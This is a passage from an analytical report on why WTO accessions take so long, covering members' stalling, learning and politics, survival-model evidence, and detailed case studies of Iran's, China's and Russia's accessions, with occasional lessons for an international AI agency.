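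Something similar can happen within trade. In the model, both incumbents sell the same good to the applicant, so a tariff cut for one helps the other. But if only one member exports a particular cheese or machine, the applicant gives up almost nothing by extending the lower tariff to everyone else. An incumbent can therefore avoid much of the resistance that MFN creates by requesting cuts only on products for which it is the main supplier.

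The model also has only one applicant, whereas real incumbents know that others will follow. Kennard (2017), in *The Politics of Expertise*, models two committees that decide one after the other, each by unanimity. The second sees what the first decided but not whether its reasons were good evidence or self-interest, so it gives the decision some weight while suspecting the motives behind it.

Members of the first committee then have another reason to insist on the outcome they want. Similarly, an existing WTO member might hold out for a promise on state-owned enterprises from a small country whose market it hardly cares about, because it expects to ask a larger applicant for the same promise later. The small country would then have to concede more to join than its own trade could explain.

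## Why accessions take years

The 38 accessions since 1995 took about ten and a half years on average, counted from the day the WTO set up the working party (Hassan and Ahmed 2024, *WTO accession and the Trade Facilitation Agreement*). The least developed countries, the United Nations' category for the poorest states, averaged almost 13 years. The 22 governments still negotiating in October 2024 had already spent 19.5 years on average. None of them has joined since, so that average has probably passed 21 years.

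Among the first 36 accessions, the Kyrgyz Republic's was the fastest, at two years and eight months, and those of Seychelles and Kazakhstan were the slowest, at 19 years and nine months each (WTO, 2022). With Comoros and Timor-Leste added, four of the 38 accessions took less than five years, 17 took between five and ten, 11 took between ten and 15, and six took 15 or more.

Newer members have generally waited longer to join. A WTO (2015) brochure gave the average wait as nine and a half years, a year less than the current average. The rise looks much steeper when the 36 accessions are sorted by date of joining.

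| Order of joining | Joined in | Average time, in years |
|---|---|---:|
| 1st to 12th | 1996–2000 | 5.6 |
| 13th to 24th | 2001–2008 | 11.0 |
| 25th to 36th | 2008–2016 | 13.8 |

These averages exaggerate the slowdown. A country whose working party dated from 1994 could join in 1999 only if its accession took about five years, so the first group consists mostly of the fastest early applicants. Slower applicants from the same years, such as Seychelles and Kazakhstan, raise the average of the last group instead.

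A fairer test is how many applicants joined within ten years of getting a working party. The WTO lists 39 working parties established before 2000, and 17 of them led to membership within ten years. Only three of the 16 established from 2000 to 2015 did. Accession has slowed, though the later applicants include Iraq, Libya and Syria, where war would have delayed any procedure.

An AI agency could hardly wait ten years to admit a state with advanced models, given how fast the technology is changing. Whether it could admit states faster than the WTO depends on what causes the delay. A deadline for existing members would help if they are stalling, but it would not help an applicant whose parliament has not passed the necessary laws.

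### Members that gain from delay

In *Strategic Delaying and Concessions Extraction in Accession Negotiations*, Eric Neumayer of the London School of Economics argues that members join working parties to delay applicants or extract concessions. He studies which members have joined working parties since 1968. If he is right, their choices should reflect their own trade interests. A member should be keener to join if trade with the applicant makes up a large share of the member's income, unless the two already have a trade agreement. It should also be keener if the two compete by selling similar goods in the same markets.

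Members that compete with an applicant have a more obvious reason to stall than members that want to sell to it. Suppose a member and an applicant both sell cotton shirts to the United States. While the applicant is outside the WTO, its shirts may face a higher American tariff, so the member's factories benefit from every year of delay. A member that wants to sell tractors to the applicant gains from delay only if holding out gets it a better deal, because delay also postpones the tariff cut it wants.

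A member with a lot of trade at stake might join a working party to speed up the talks or to slow them down, so who joins is weak evidence about how long the talks last. The applicants with the most valuable markets have not consistently waited longest, as they should have if members mostly stalled to extract concessions. China and Russia did wait a long time, but Viet Nam and Saudi Arabia took about 12 years each, while Vanuatu took 17 and Seychelles almost 20. Davis and Wilf analysed accession talks between 1948 and 2014 and found no clear relationship between their length and the size of the applicant's economy or the share of its trade that went to members.

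### Members that learn

Members may also have learned through practice to bargain for more. *The political economy of WTO accession* (Jones, 2009) found that as the number of completed accessions grew, applicants waited longer, accepted more commitments on rules and agreed to lower tariff ceilings. Jones takes this as a sign of such learning.

Existing WTO members could start from the commitments of earlier applicants and ask new applicants to add to them. Each addition takes time to negotiate and, if it requires a new law, more time to carry out.

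Jones's evidence on terms is more convincing than the evidence on waiting times, because slow applicants are bound to finish late whether or not anyone learns. Tariffs and commitments are not tied to the finishing date in this way. Pelc found that later applicants conceded more, but that those that negotiated for longer conceded less. This also fits learning better than the view that delay extracts concessions.

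Still, the number of completed accessions rises over time, so anything else that changed steadily after 1995 could produce the same pattern. The easiest applicants may have joined first. Jones also points out that the WTO covers more policies than the GATT did and has stronger means of enforcement, which makes accession more detailed and legalistic. Members have good reason to take more care over promises they can enforce, even if they have learned nothing about bargaining.

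### Friends and rivals

Davis and Wilf argue that politics matters more than trade, both in how members treat applicants and in when countries apply, since unfriendly countries expect obstacles and wait. They therefore studied how long countries took to apply, using a sample of up to 144 potential members, and how long talks lasted for 80 applicants that had to negotiate.

Only 62 of those 80 had joined by the end of the period. An average of completed accessions would leave out the other 18, which include some of the slowest. Davis and Wilf used a Cox proportional hazards model, which can include them because it counts each year a country is still negotiating as evidence.

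The model estimates the hazard, which here is roughly the chance that a country still negotiating will join in a given year. It has the form

*h*(*t*) = *h*₀(*t*) × exp(*β*₁*X*₁ + … + *β*ₚ*X*ₚ).

The baseline *h*₀(*t*) can rise or fall as the talks go on, and each *X* is a characteristic of the country, such as how democratic it is. A one-point increase in *X*₁ multiplies the hazard by exp(*β*₁), called the hazard ratio. A ratio above 1 means faster accession. If an applicant would otherwise have an 8 per cent chance of joining each year, a ratio of 1.5 raises that to 12 per cent. If the chance stayed the same every year, the average wait would fall from 12.5 years to a little over eight.

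The table gives Davis and Wilf's hazard ratios. Those for time to apply come from a version of the model with 133 countries.

| Characteristic | Time to apply | Length of talks |
|---|---|---|
| Democracy, per point (−10 to 10) | 1.057 | 1.037 (significant only at the 10% level) |
| UN votes similar to those of the US, per point (−100 to 100) | 1.013 | 1.011 |
| Each ally among the members | 1.062 | 1.030 (not significant) |
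| Trade openness (logarithm) | 1.219 (not significant) | 1.328 (not significant) |

The ratios look small because the units are small. Bulgaria in the early 1980s and Bolivia over the four decades to 1987 differed by about 38 points in how closely they voted with the United States. A gap of that size multiplies the yearly chance of completing the talks by about 1.5. A ten-point increase in the democracy score multiplies it by about 1.4, although that estimate is less certain.

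Alliances are clearly associated with earlier applications but not with shorter talks. Davis and Wilf explain that many allies had already joined as founders or former colonies, so the countries with the easiest entry are missing from the sample. Trade openness has no statistically significant effect on the length of talks, but its hazard ratio is well above 1, so the data are too imprecise to rule out that open economies finish talks faster.

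Davis and Wilf also compared countries' UN voting with the demands they faced during accession. Countries that voted more like the United States faced smaller working parties, accepted fewer commitment paragraphs and cut their tariffs less. South Korea joined in 1967 after only three working party meetings, while its government still intervened heavily in the economy. The United States had dropped its demands on cars, and other members added none of their own.

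Davis and Wilf acknowledge that observational data do not allow definitive causal claims. For example, a country that votes with the United States may also resemble it economically, and so have fewer laws to change. Their model controls for income and openness to trade but not for how much legal reform an applicant needs.

### Iran's thirty years

Politics is much easier to identify in Iran's case. The WTO's *Iran* page dates the application to 19 July 1996. For almost nine years the United States refused to let the General Council set up a working party, saying it was still reviewing Iran's trade policies. In December 2004 the council set up working parties for Afghanistan and Iraq, which the United States had encouraged to apply. The council's chairman was still holding consultations on Iran's eight-year-old request, according to Scoop's *WTO working parties for Afghanistan and Iraq*.

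The United States stopped blocking Iran's application to join the WTO on 26 May 2005. The day before, according to the Pakistani newspaper Dawn, Iran had agreed with Britain, France and Germany to continue talks about its nuclear programme. The three governments had repeatedly offered to help with the application in return for cooperation on the nuclear issue.

Iran then took four and a half years to submit its memorandum, and members did not receive its answers to their questions until December 2011. After that, members could not agree on a chair for the working party. The working party had not met by 2014, and it still had no chair in January 2022. The Third World Network reported in April 2026 that the 2015 nuclear agreement had raised hopes of progress, but that the Trump administration soon ended them. In 2026 the WTO still listed Iran among the governments it invited to a training course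 on accession.

The Europeans used Iran's application as a bargaining chip, though members were hardly delaying it to get lower tariffs, since they had not begun to negotiate over tariffs. Strategic delay and politics can therefore overlap, because a member may hold up an applicant to gain something unrelated to trade.

### Reform and opposition at home

According to the WTO's 2015 brochure, the length of an accession varies with the commitment of the applicant's government. This view is convenient for an organisation run by its existing members, but the amount of work involved makes it plausible. Uzbekistan's long list of legal changes includes equal registration fees for domestic firms and firms with foreign investment, and equal patent fees for residents and non-residents, according to UzA's *Özbekistonda JSTga aʼzo böliş jarayoni doirasida amalga oşirilayotgan işlar yuqori baholandi*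 (2026). Officials have to draft even small changes like these and overcome objections from anyone who preferred the old rules.

Hassan and Ahmed list other difficulties. Governments struggle to maintain political support and keep a negotiating team together for a process that can last decades. Many have little experience of trade negotiations and too few analysts to work out what a concession would cost. Some of these problems get worse the longer an accession takes, because the officials who understand it are more likely to leave.

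This may be why the least developed countries take longer. Among the first 36 accessions, they averaged 12 years and six months, compared with nine years and four months for other applicants. Most of them have small markets, so exporters elsewhere had little to gain from delaying their accession. Members may still have wanted to set precedents for larger applicants, however.

Domestic politics can also stop a country that is close to joining. According to the WTO, Bosnia and Herzegovina had only a handful of issues left to settle at the beginning of 2022, but domestic turmoil had stalled the remaining legislation. The country is still not a member. In 1979 Mexico's president, José López Portillo, broke off nearly completed talks to join the GATT after a widely publicised national debate. Davis and Wilf explain the decision as a show of independence from the United States. Mexico joined seven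 years later.

Changes of pace within a single accession are probably the best evidence that the applicant's own effort matters, because the rules and most of the members stay the same. After two decades of little progress, Ethiopia had two working party meetings within six months in 2025, which Addis Fortune called an uncommon pace. Its negotiators submitted 50 new legislative documents and answered more than 200 questions. By March 2026 the Secretariat had turned the elements of a report into a full draft, according to ENA's *WTO Director-General Praises Ethiopia’s Progress in Accession Talks* (2026). But more than 30 countries were backing Ethiopia's application by then, so the faster pace may also reflect greater willingness among members.

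### Who was waiting for whom

The applicant's own reforms probably take up most of the time in an ordinary accession, while political obstruction explains some of the extreme cases. There is less evidence that members prolong the talks for commercial gain. But the total length of an accession is a poor guide to how much each cause contributes, because one cause can work through another.

If a member insists that an applicant abolish an export tax that WTO rules allow, and the applicant's parliament takes three years to agree, the delay looks like slow domestic reform, even though it would not have happened without the member's demand. Similarly, if members ask less of their political friends, those friends have fewer laws to pass, so their shorter accessions could be evidence for either politics or reform as the explanation. Learning can lengthen accessions in the same way, because each demand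 that members copy from an earlier accession gives the next applicant more to do.

The dates of individual steps are more informative. In Iran's case, they show that members held up the process at the start and again over appointing a chair, while Iran was slow in between. Similar dates for every applicant, including when each round of questions was sent and answered, would show which side was holding up the talks at each stage, but not always why. Iran, for example, may have taken so long over its memorandum because it doubted that the United States would ever let it join.

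## China's fifteen-year accession

China asked for its seat in the GATT in July 1986 and became a member of the WTO in December 2001. Officials from both sides have described most of the steps in between. China and the existing members each held up the talks at different times, and some of the longest delays had little to do with trade.

### A claim to an old seat

China was a founding member of the GATT, signed for by its Nationalist government. That government lost the civil war, fled to Taiwan and withdrew from the treaty in 1950. According to SUNS (1989), a trade bulletin from Geneva, friends of the Communist government in Beijing disputed the Nationalists' right to withdraw on China's behalf. In 1986 Beijing therefore asked to "resume" its membership, as if China had never left.

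China was slow to apply to join the GATT. In 1971 two Chinese ministries advised against taking part, calling it "a tool for the imperialists" (Gao, Raess and Zeng, *Setting the Stage*, 2023). By 1982 GATT members accounted for 80 per cent of China's trade, and five government bodies recommended joining to get most-favoured-nation (MFN) tariffs.

As a returning founder, China could hope to join on easy terms. In March 1988 it told the working party that it was a developing country, entitled to other members' concessions without making any in return (SUNS 1988). Members replied that China was a centrally planned economy whose imports did not depend on prices or tariffs. This objection was serious because if a ministry decides how many foreign tractors the country will buy, lowering the tariff on tractors won't increase imports.

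China's 1987 memorandum described the goal of its reforms as a "planned commodity economy". Gao and colleagues read the phrase as a euphemism for a market economy, chosen to get past hardliners in the Communist Party. Members in Geneva had to guess how far the reforms would go.

### Tiananmen and the founders' deadline

By the spring of 1989 the working party had begun to discuss terms. American trade officials thought they had settled nearly everything they needed from China and planned to send a delegation in late June to finish the work. On 4 June the Chinese army crushed the protests around Tiananmen Square. The diplomat Gilbert Donahue says in an oral history from ADST, an American archive of diplomats' recollections, that he had to phone the trade officials and tell them the visit was off.

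The working party also postponed its July meeting, with China's agreement. A GATT spokesman denied that this was a sanction, according to the Los Angeles Times' *GATT Delays Action on China Bid* (1989). A briefing note of the time in the HKinTexts archive states that other members saw no purpose in continuing until the future of China's reforms was clearer. There were probably both political and economic reasons for the delay. The Americans had cancelled their visit as part of a general freeze on contacts, and nobody could be sure in 1989 that the reforms would survive.

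SUNS (1990) suggested that interest had also fallen because the changes in Eastern Europe had made China less useful to the West. The talks may have resumed in name as early as December 1989, the date given in a news timeline republished by IATP, an American policy institute. But SUNS's *China Working Party Resumes, U.S. and EC Seek More Information* (1992) describes the work on terms as virtually suspended until October 1992.

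Two decisions that autumn restarted work on China's application. China allowed the GATT to consider Taiwan's application, and in return members took up China's again. The Communist Party also adopted a "socialist market economy" as its official goal, which gave members a clearer idea of where reform was heading.

China then tried to finish negotiations by the end of 1994 so that it could be a founding member of the WTO. *WTO Start-Off Without China, but Doors Not Closed* (Raghavan 1994) describes how the attempt failed. China's chief negotiator, Long Yongtu, complained of constantly moving targets, such as those on banking. He said that China first offered to admit foreign banks to coastal areas, and the other side asked for Beijing and some inland cities as well. When China agreed to Beijing and ten to twelve provincial capitals, the other side asked for the whole country.

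Some participants told Raghavan that both sides had misjudged the deadline. Founding membership carried no extra rights, but China had made it a matter of prestige, so the United States and others thought China would accept any terms to get it. The American negotiators also had little freedom, because under the Jackson-Vanik amendment they could not promise China full MFN treatment without Congress's approval.

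In December 1995 China applied again, this time under Article XII, and the GATT working party became a WTO one. China's old claim as an original party to the GATT had gained it very little. The preamble to its accession protocol mentions that status, but none of the terms that follow depend on it.

### A developing country, with exceptions

China still insisted on joining as a developing country. The WTO agreements give such countries more time to comply and higher limits on some subsidies, so the status could be worth a lot to an economy of China's size. In 1993 China asked for its accession protocol to mention this status, as Mexico's did. According to SUNS (1993), the working party replied that a developing country's rights came from the GATT's provisions, whatever its protocol might say.

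The United States wanted China to accept the duties of a more developed country. The two sides eventually settled the matter separately for each agreement. In the WTO working party's report, some members call this a "pragmatic approach" and justify it by China's size, rapid growth and unfinished transition from a planned economy.

China could go on calling itself a developing country, but it lost many of the privileges of that status. It got a *de minimis* threshold of 8.5 per cent for farm subsidies, between the 10 per cent for developing countries and the 5 per cent for developed ones. It also gave up export subsidies and the extra five years that developing countries had been given to remove certain conditions on foreign investment.

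### The agreement with the United States

By early 1999 China had concluded its talks with 12 members and had cut its average tariff from 43 to 17 per cent in three years, according to *Behind China's World Trade Organization agreement with the USA* (Lai 2001). The next talks, and by far the most important, were with the United States. American negotiators wanted access to China's markets for farm goods, manufactures and services, and special rules to protect that access and limit surges of Chinese exports.

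China's premier, Zhu Rongji, wanted MFN tariffs and foreign investment, and hoped that foreign competition would force state-owned firms to reform. Many ministries disagreed. The telecommunications ministry had declared foreign investment in its sector illegal only the year before.

Premier Zhu Rongji arrived in Washington in April 1999 with a large offer. China would lower its industrial tariffs to an average of 9.5 per cent and open its insurance and telecommunications markets in stages. President Clinton declined to conclude the deal. At the White House's *Press Briefing by National Economic Advisor Gene Sperling* (1999), officials listed unresolved issues, including banking, securities, car loans, films and textiles. The two governments had agreed on special anti-dumping and safeguard rules but not on how long these would last.

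Others gave political explanations. Lai argues that Clinton feared defeat in a Republican Congress that was then accusing China of stealing nuclear secrets. According to the journalist David Sanger, Clinton's advisers also cited Congress and added that the president was preoccupied with the war over Kosovo. Clinton denied that opposition from American trade unions had made him walk away. The open issues were real, and the diplomat Robert Goldberg told ADST that an April agreement would have been worse for the United States than the one it eventually got.

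Washington then published China's concessions, including some that were still under negotiation. In Beijing, six ministries and a state bureau demanded to know who had approved the concessions and why nobody had consulted them. Some officials compared Zhu's concessions to the humiliating terms that a Chinese warlord had once accepted from Japan. Zhu reportedly offered to resign. On 8 May a NATO aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing Chinese citizens, and China put off the trade talks for four months.

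Restarting the talks took political work on both sides. The two governments had largely settled compensation for the embassy by the end of August, and Clinton and President Jiang Zemin agreed in September to resume. Clinton telephoned Jiang twice more that autumn. The National Bureau of Asian Research, an American institute, concluded that the administration had realised its mistake in April. On the Chinese side, Lai gives most of the credit to the small circle of leaders who made the decision, because they could bypass the ministries that opposed it.

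The final talks, in Beijing, were supposed to last two days and took six. They first stalled over developing-country status, until the Americans reportedly accepted China's position on the evening of 12 November. Zhu met them the next morning. China later agreed to foreign stakes of up to 49 or 50 per cent in telecommunications. The United States gave up its demand for control and its demand that China end the state monopoly on fertiliser sales, which Chinese negotiators said protected peasants.

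On 15 November, with the American team's luggage already on the plane, chief negotiator Charlene Barshefsky made a last stop at the trade ministry and found Zhu waiting, according to EBSCO's *United States and China Sign Trade Deal*. The two sides signed a deal that afternoon under which the special anti-dumping rule would last 15 years and the safeguard 12.

### The European Union, Congress and the last two years

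The European Union reached its own agreement with China on 19 May 2000. Its trade commissioner, Pascal Lamy, said that the American deal had met 80 per cent of Europe's needs and that the EU had obtained another 16 or 17 per cent, according to Northern Nevada Business Weekly's *China concludes trade deal with Europe, putting Congress on the spot*. The main obstacle was Europe's request that foreigners be allowed majority ownership of mobile telephone and life insurance companies. China refused, and Lamy decided to respect this "red line" and ask for compensation elsewhere, the journalist Shada Islam reported.

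The compensation included seven licences for European insurers and the opening of China's mobile telephone market two years earlier than it had promised the United States. China also cut tariffs on 150 products from an average of 18.6 to 10.9 per cent. *The Sino-EU Agreement on China's Accession to the WTO* (2000) describes these products as ranging from gin to building materials. American exporters would get the same tariffs under the MFN rule, but the EU had chosen goods that mattered particularly to Europe.

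The EU signed just as the US Congress was about to vote on permanent normal trade relations, the American name for permanent MFN treatment. Until then China's MFN status had to be renewed every year. After Tiananmen a majority in Congress wanted to remove it, and the first President Bush had to find 34 senators to uphold a veto. Mark Mohr, then on the State Department's China desk, recalls in the same ADST history that the first such vote succeeded by a margin of one.

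Yearly renewal was incompatible with the unconditional MFN treatment that WTO members must give each other. If Congress had refused to end yearly renewal, China could still have joined, but the United States would have had no right to the concessions its negotiators had obtained. Clinton (2000) made this argument in *Statement on China-European Union Negotiations on China's Accession*, warning that a vote against the bill would hand the Chinese market to competitors in Europe and Japan. The House of Representatives passed the bill by 237 votes to 197 on 24 May, and the Senate passed it by 83 to 15 in September.

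The working party did not meet between July 1998 and March 2000. It then met ten times in eighteen months to finish the multilateral terms. China used these meetings to reject or soften some of members' demands, according to *Analysis of China's Accession Commitments in the WTO*. The EU and China did not settle their remaining bilateral issues until 20 June 2001, according to the European Commission (2001). Ministers approved the package at Doha on 10 November, and China became a member on 11 December.

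### What China agreed to

China's protocol of accession has 11 pages, nine annexes and 143 binding paragraphs from the working party's report, by Qin's count in *"WTO-Plus" Obligations and Their Implications for the WTO Legal System* (2003). Other protocols from those years have a standard text of no more than two pages. The table lists six of the most important clauses in China's protocol, *Accession of the People's Republic of China* (WTO, 2001).

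| Clause | Type | End |
|---|---|---|
| Right to import and export (section 5) | WTO-plus | None |
| No required technology transfer (7.3) | WTO-plus | None |
| No export duties outside an agreed list (11.3) | WTO-plus | None |
| Price comparison in anti-dumping cases (15) | WTO-minus | 11 December 2016, in part |
| Product-specific safeguard (16) | WTO-minus | 11 December 2013 |
| Yearly review (18) | WTO-plus | 2011 |

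**Trading rights.** Before it joined, China let only about 35,000 of its enterprises import and export. Foreign sellers feared that these state-approved middlemen would keep their goods out even if tariffs were low. China promised to let every enterprise in the country trade in almost all goods within three years, and gave foreign firms the same right even if they had no presence in China. It kept state trading for some products, including grain, sugar, tobacco and fertiliser. China met the deadline by replacing approval with simple registration in July 2004.

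**Technology transfer.** Foreign companies complained that they had to hand over technology in order to invest. Section 7.3 bars Chinese authorities from making approval of an investment or import depend on technology transfer, local research, exports or the use of Chinese parts, and from refusing an investor because a Chinese competitor already exists. The WTO's general agreement on investment measures covers only a few of these practices, such as local-content rules, and Barshefsky called the clause on technology "very unique". But section 7.3 applies to conditions set by authorities, so a foreign firm that gives in to pressure from a Chinese business partner may find it hard to show a breach.

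**Export duties.** China gave up the right to tax its exports, except for products listed in an annex. An export tax on a raw material makes it cheaper for domestic factories and more expensive for foreign ones, so importers of Chinese minerals had reason to want the clause. It attracted little notice at first. Barshefsky did not mention it when listing the special rules in April 1999, and Qin did not include it among the seven kinds of WTO-plus obligation she identified in 2003. The clause became one of the most bitterly disputed parts of the protocol after China lost a case over its restrictions on raw materials.

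Ordinary WTO safeguard rules let a government temporarily restrict a surge of imports that causes serious injury to its industry, but the restrictions must normally apply to imports from every country. Section 16 of China's accession protocol let members restrict Chinese goods alone, and required proof only of material injury, a lower standard. A member had to hold talks with China first, but could limit imports if the two sides did not agree within 60 days. China had to wait at least two years before retaliating, or three if its exports had risen in absolute terms.

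Members feared China's manufacturing capacity. If one member shut out Chinese goods, another could impose its own limits to keep those goods from flooding its market. A separate safeguard for textiles ran until the end of 2008.

The United States pressed for a clause requiring yearly reviews because it wanted the WTO to watch whether China kept its promises. Sixteen WTO bodies and then the General Council reviewed China's compliance every year for eight years, with a final review in the tenth year. Other large traders had a general policy review every two or four years, which was not meant to enforce anything.

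The first review, in 2002, produced no conclusions or recommendations. In one committee, China refused to answer questions from the United States, the EU, Japan and Canada in writing, on the grounds that the protocol did not require it to. Gao and colleagues note that the chairman of the General Council still gave China an A+. A review that needs the cooperation of the country under review and ends in a body that decides by consensus is evidently a weak form of control, even when the treaty makes it compulsory.

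### How the price-comparison rule works

Dumping means selling a product abroad for less than its normal value, which is usually its price in the exporter's home market. If dumped imports injure an industry, the importing country may charge an extra duty up to the dumping margin:

margin = (normal value − export price) ÷ export price.

Suppose a Chinese factory sells a steel lamp for $18 at home and exports it to the United States for $20. Under the ordinary calculation, the dumping margin is (18 − 20) ÷ 20, or minus 10 per cent, so there is no dumping and no duty.

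Section 15 let an importing country ignore Chinese prices unless the producers could clearly show that market conditions prevailed in their industry. The importing country could instead value the producers' inputs at prices from another country.

| Cost of one lamp | At Chinese prices | At another country's prices |
|---|---:|---:|
| 4 kg of steel | $7 | $10 |
| 2 hours of labour | $4 | $6 |
| 10 kWh of electricity | $1 | $2 |
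| Overheads and profit | $6 | $6 |
| Normal value | $18 | $24 |

The margin is now (24 − 20) ÷ 20, or 20 per cent, so the importing country can charge $4 on each lamp, although the factory has changed nothing. The result also depends on which country supplies the prices, and Section 15 contains no rule for choosing it. If an hour of labour in the chosen country costs $5 instead of $3, the normal value rises to $28 and the margin to 40 per cent.

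The case for this method is that a government controlling the price of steel can make the domestic price of a steel lamp meaningless. If the steel in a lamp costs $10 to make and the state holds its price at $7, the ordinary calculation misses a $3 subsidy. But the method also raises the labour cost used in the calculation, and Chinese labour may have been cheap simply because China was poor. The clause gave importers no reason to separate the effects of state control from those of poverty.

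Chinese exporters faced 1,478 anti-dumping investigations between 1995 and 2020, almost a quarter of the world total, according to Gao and colleagues.

One provision of section 15 let importing countries disregard Chinese prices when producers could not prove that they operated under market conditions. It expired after 15 years, which China took to mean that every WTO member would then treat it as a market economy. The EU and the United States refused in 2016. China brought cases against both but let the EU case lapse in 2020. A parallel rule, which allows importing countries to use foreign prices when measuring Chinese subsidies, has no end date.

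### Discriminatory, too weak, or both

Qin objects that members bargained over rules of conduct in China's protocol as if they were tariffs. Tariffs and service commitments have always differed from country to country, and members can renegotiate them, but the WTO's rules of conduct are meant to be the same for everyone and are extremely hard to amend. By negotiating special rules for China, members created a separate body of law for one country, and it will probably be permanent wherever they set no expiry date.

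Qin accepts some of the special rules, such as the promise to let markets set most prices, which made sense for a country leaving central planning and had no equivalent in WTO rules. The duties on transparency and judicial review are harder to justify, because many developing countries had similar problems but were not held to the same duties. One of these duties required China to translate every national or local trade regulation into English, French or Spanish within 90 days, and China was already behind by the end of its first year. Qin considers the investment clauses the least justified, because they gave large investors something those investors had failed to get from the membership as a whole.

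Qin is most troubled that neither the protocol nor the working party's report explains why China needed different rules. Unequal treatment can be legitimate if there is a good reason for it, but here a judge has no stated reason to work from. American negotiators had reasons, and Barshefsky gave some to reporters in April 1999, including the role of the state in China's economy. The negotiators could have put their reasons in the treaty, but they might then have had to defend applying a rule to China and not to other countries with large state sectors.

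Chinese officials made the same complaint more angrily. After China lost the raw materials case, Li Zhongzhou, who had worked on the original GATT application, wrote that the ruling made China a "second-class citizen". Gao and colleagues connect this reaction to memories of the "century of humiliation" that began with the Opium War, and describe how China went from eagerly learning WTO rules to doubting their value.

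Many people in Washington came to the opposite conclusion. In 2017 the first Trump administration declared that the United States had made a mistake in admitting China, according to Georgetown University's interview series on US-China relations. American critics complain that the Chinese state kept directing the economy through subsidies, state-owned firms and pressure on foreign companies to share technology, and that the 2001 accession terms could not stop it.

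China's record supports that complaint on subsidies but not on tariffs. China cut its average tariff from 15.3 per cent in 2001 to 9.9 per cent in 2005, and its central and local governments reviewed or repealed many thousands of regulations. However, China did not report its subsidies to the WTO until 2006, nearly five years late, and reported none by local governments until 2016. In 2011 the United States filed a list of more than 200 subsidies that it said China had left out.

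The difference is probably that outsiders can check some promises more easily than others. Anyone can compare a tariff with the figure in a schedule. China also promised not to influence the commercial decisions of state-owned firms, "directly or indirectly", but a foreign government can rarely find out why a Chinese steelmaker chose one supplier over another. The terms could therefore be harsher than those of other members and still too weak to do what the Americans wanted. More rules that were hard for outsiders to check would have made the protocol more discriminatory without necessarily making it more effective.

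Setting expiry dates in advance was another weakness. Members agreed to give up their special anti-dumping rule after 15 years, presumably because they expected China to be much closer to a market economy by then. This looked reasonable for some years, but according to Gao and colleagues, Chinese leaders began to question further market reforms after 2008, when China's economy came through the financial crisis better than Western economies did. If the founders of an AI agency set a date for lifting a restriction on a late joiner, they would also be guessing how that state will develop, in a field that changes faster than trade.

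The two governments have since moved further apart. In August 2025 the US Trade Representative, Jamieson Greer, wrote in the *New York Times* that China had been the biggest winner from the WTO-centred order. In September 2025 China's premier, Li Qiang, told a meeting at the United Nations that China would seek no new special and differential treatment in current or future WTO negotiations. China kept its developing-country status, and the pledge does not change existing terms such as the 8.5 per cent subsidy threshold.

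## Russia's nineteen-year accession

Russia applied to join the GATT in June 1993 and became the WTO's 156th member on 22 August 2012. Its accession took almost four years longer than China's, although members had less to fear from its exports, which were mainly oil, gas and metals. Russia's stop-start reforms account for much of that time. The last obstacle was a dispute with Georgia over customs posts. Georgia is Russia's neighbour, and its economy was less than one per cent the size of Russia's.

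The GATT set up a working party on Russia's accession on 16 June 1993, and more than 60 members eventually took part, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Russia’s Accession to the WTO and Its Implications for the United States*. In *The 2012 WTO accession of Russia* (2015), the Russian negotiators Medvedkov and Lyakishev call it the biggest and longest working party in WTO history, though those of Seychelles and Kazakhstan lasted a few months longer. The negotiators warn applicants that a member can join a working party at any time, even at the last minute or just after completing its own accession.

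Georgia joined the WTO in June 2000, seven years into Russia's negotiations. If Russia had joined first, Georgia would have had no say in Russia's entry and would have needed Russia's consent to join.

### Gas prices and the Kyoto Protocol

Russia submitted its memorandum in March 1994, and the working party first met in July 1995, according to *Russian Federation*, a page by the Office of the United States Trade Representative. Members then spent about two years asking questions. Russia made its first tariff offer in February 1998, six months before a financial crisis. After 1998, the working party did not meet again until May 2000. The Congressional Research Service observes that the accession sped up and slowed down with Russia's economic reforms. Russia passed much of the necessary legislation during Vladimir Putin's first term as president, which began in 2000.

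Russia reached a bilateral agreement with the European Union, its largest trading partner, on 21 May 2004. The hardest issue was the price of natural gas. Russian factories paid about $28 for a thousand cubic metres, while foreign customers paid over $100. Making a tonne of ammonia, the basis of most fertiliser, takes roughly a thousand cubic metres of gas, so a Russian producer had a cost advantage of more than $70 a tonne over a European competitor that bought Russian gas.

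The Economist (2004) reported that the EU first wanted Russia to raise domestic prices to the export level. The EU settled for $37–42 by 2006 and $49–57 by 2010, for industrial users only. According to an EU statement reproduced in *Afspraak met EU brengt Rusland dichter bij lidmaatschap WHO* (2004), these increases were in line with Russia's own energy strategy. Russia had therefore promised little beyond what it already planned.

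The EU probably accepted so little partly because it wanted Russia to ratify the Kyoto Protocol, a treaty to cut greenhouse gas emissions. The treaty could take effect only if enough of the industrialised world's largest emitters ratified it, and after the United States rejected it, it could not do so without Russia. In January 2004 the EU's enlargement commissioner, Günter Verheugen, spoke of signs of a link between the Kyoto and WTO negotiations, according to DW's *Fresh Bid to Secure Russian Signature to Kyoto* (2004). He saw the link as a Russian attempt to get the EU to relax some of its demands.

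On the day of the deal, Putin said, "The EU has met us halfway in talks over the WTO", and promised to speed up ratification of the Kyoto Protocol, DW's *EU Backs Russian Entry to WTO* (2004) reported. He denied that Russia had packaged the two issues together, according to Frontline's *A new beginning*. But an environmental campaigner quoted in the Jamestown Foundation's *Putin Moves To Back Kyoto Protocol* said that Russia's economy ministry, which was running the WTO talks, had wanted to use Kyoto as a bargaining chip. Russia ratified the protocol that November.

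An applicant usually has little to offer existing members except concessions on its own trade policy. Russia could also veto a treaty that the EU badly wanted, and it seems to have used that power to reduce the concessions it had to make to join.

### The American deal, the war and the joint bid

The United States signed its agreement with Russia in November 2006, after focusing particularly on services in the negotiations. Russia agreed to raise the limit on foreign ownership in its banking sector from 15 to 50 per cent. It refused to let foreign banks open branches, so they would have to set up subsidiaries that the Russian central bank could regulate.

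In August 2008 the working party accepted a revised draft of its report as a solid basis for finishing the multilateral talks. Russia and Georgia went to war that month. Russia then recognised Abkhazia and South Ossetia, two breakaway regions of Georgia, as independent states.

By mid-2009 Russia had completed most of its bilateral deals and appeared close to joining. But on 9 June Putin, by then prime minister, announced that Russia would drop its application and reapply with Belarus and Kazakhstan as a customs union. The WTO had never admitted several applicants as one member, and the three countries had reached different stages in their talks. Members and WTO officials resisted the plan, and the three governments returned to separate applications. The Congressional Research Service estimates that the episode delayed Russia's accession by about a year.

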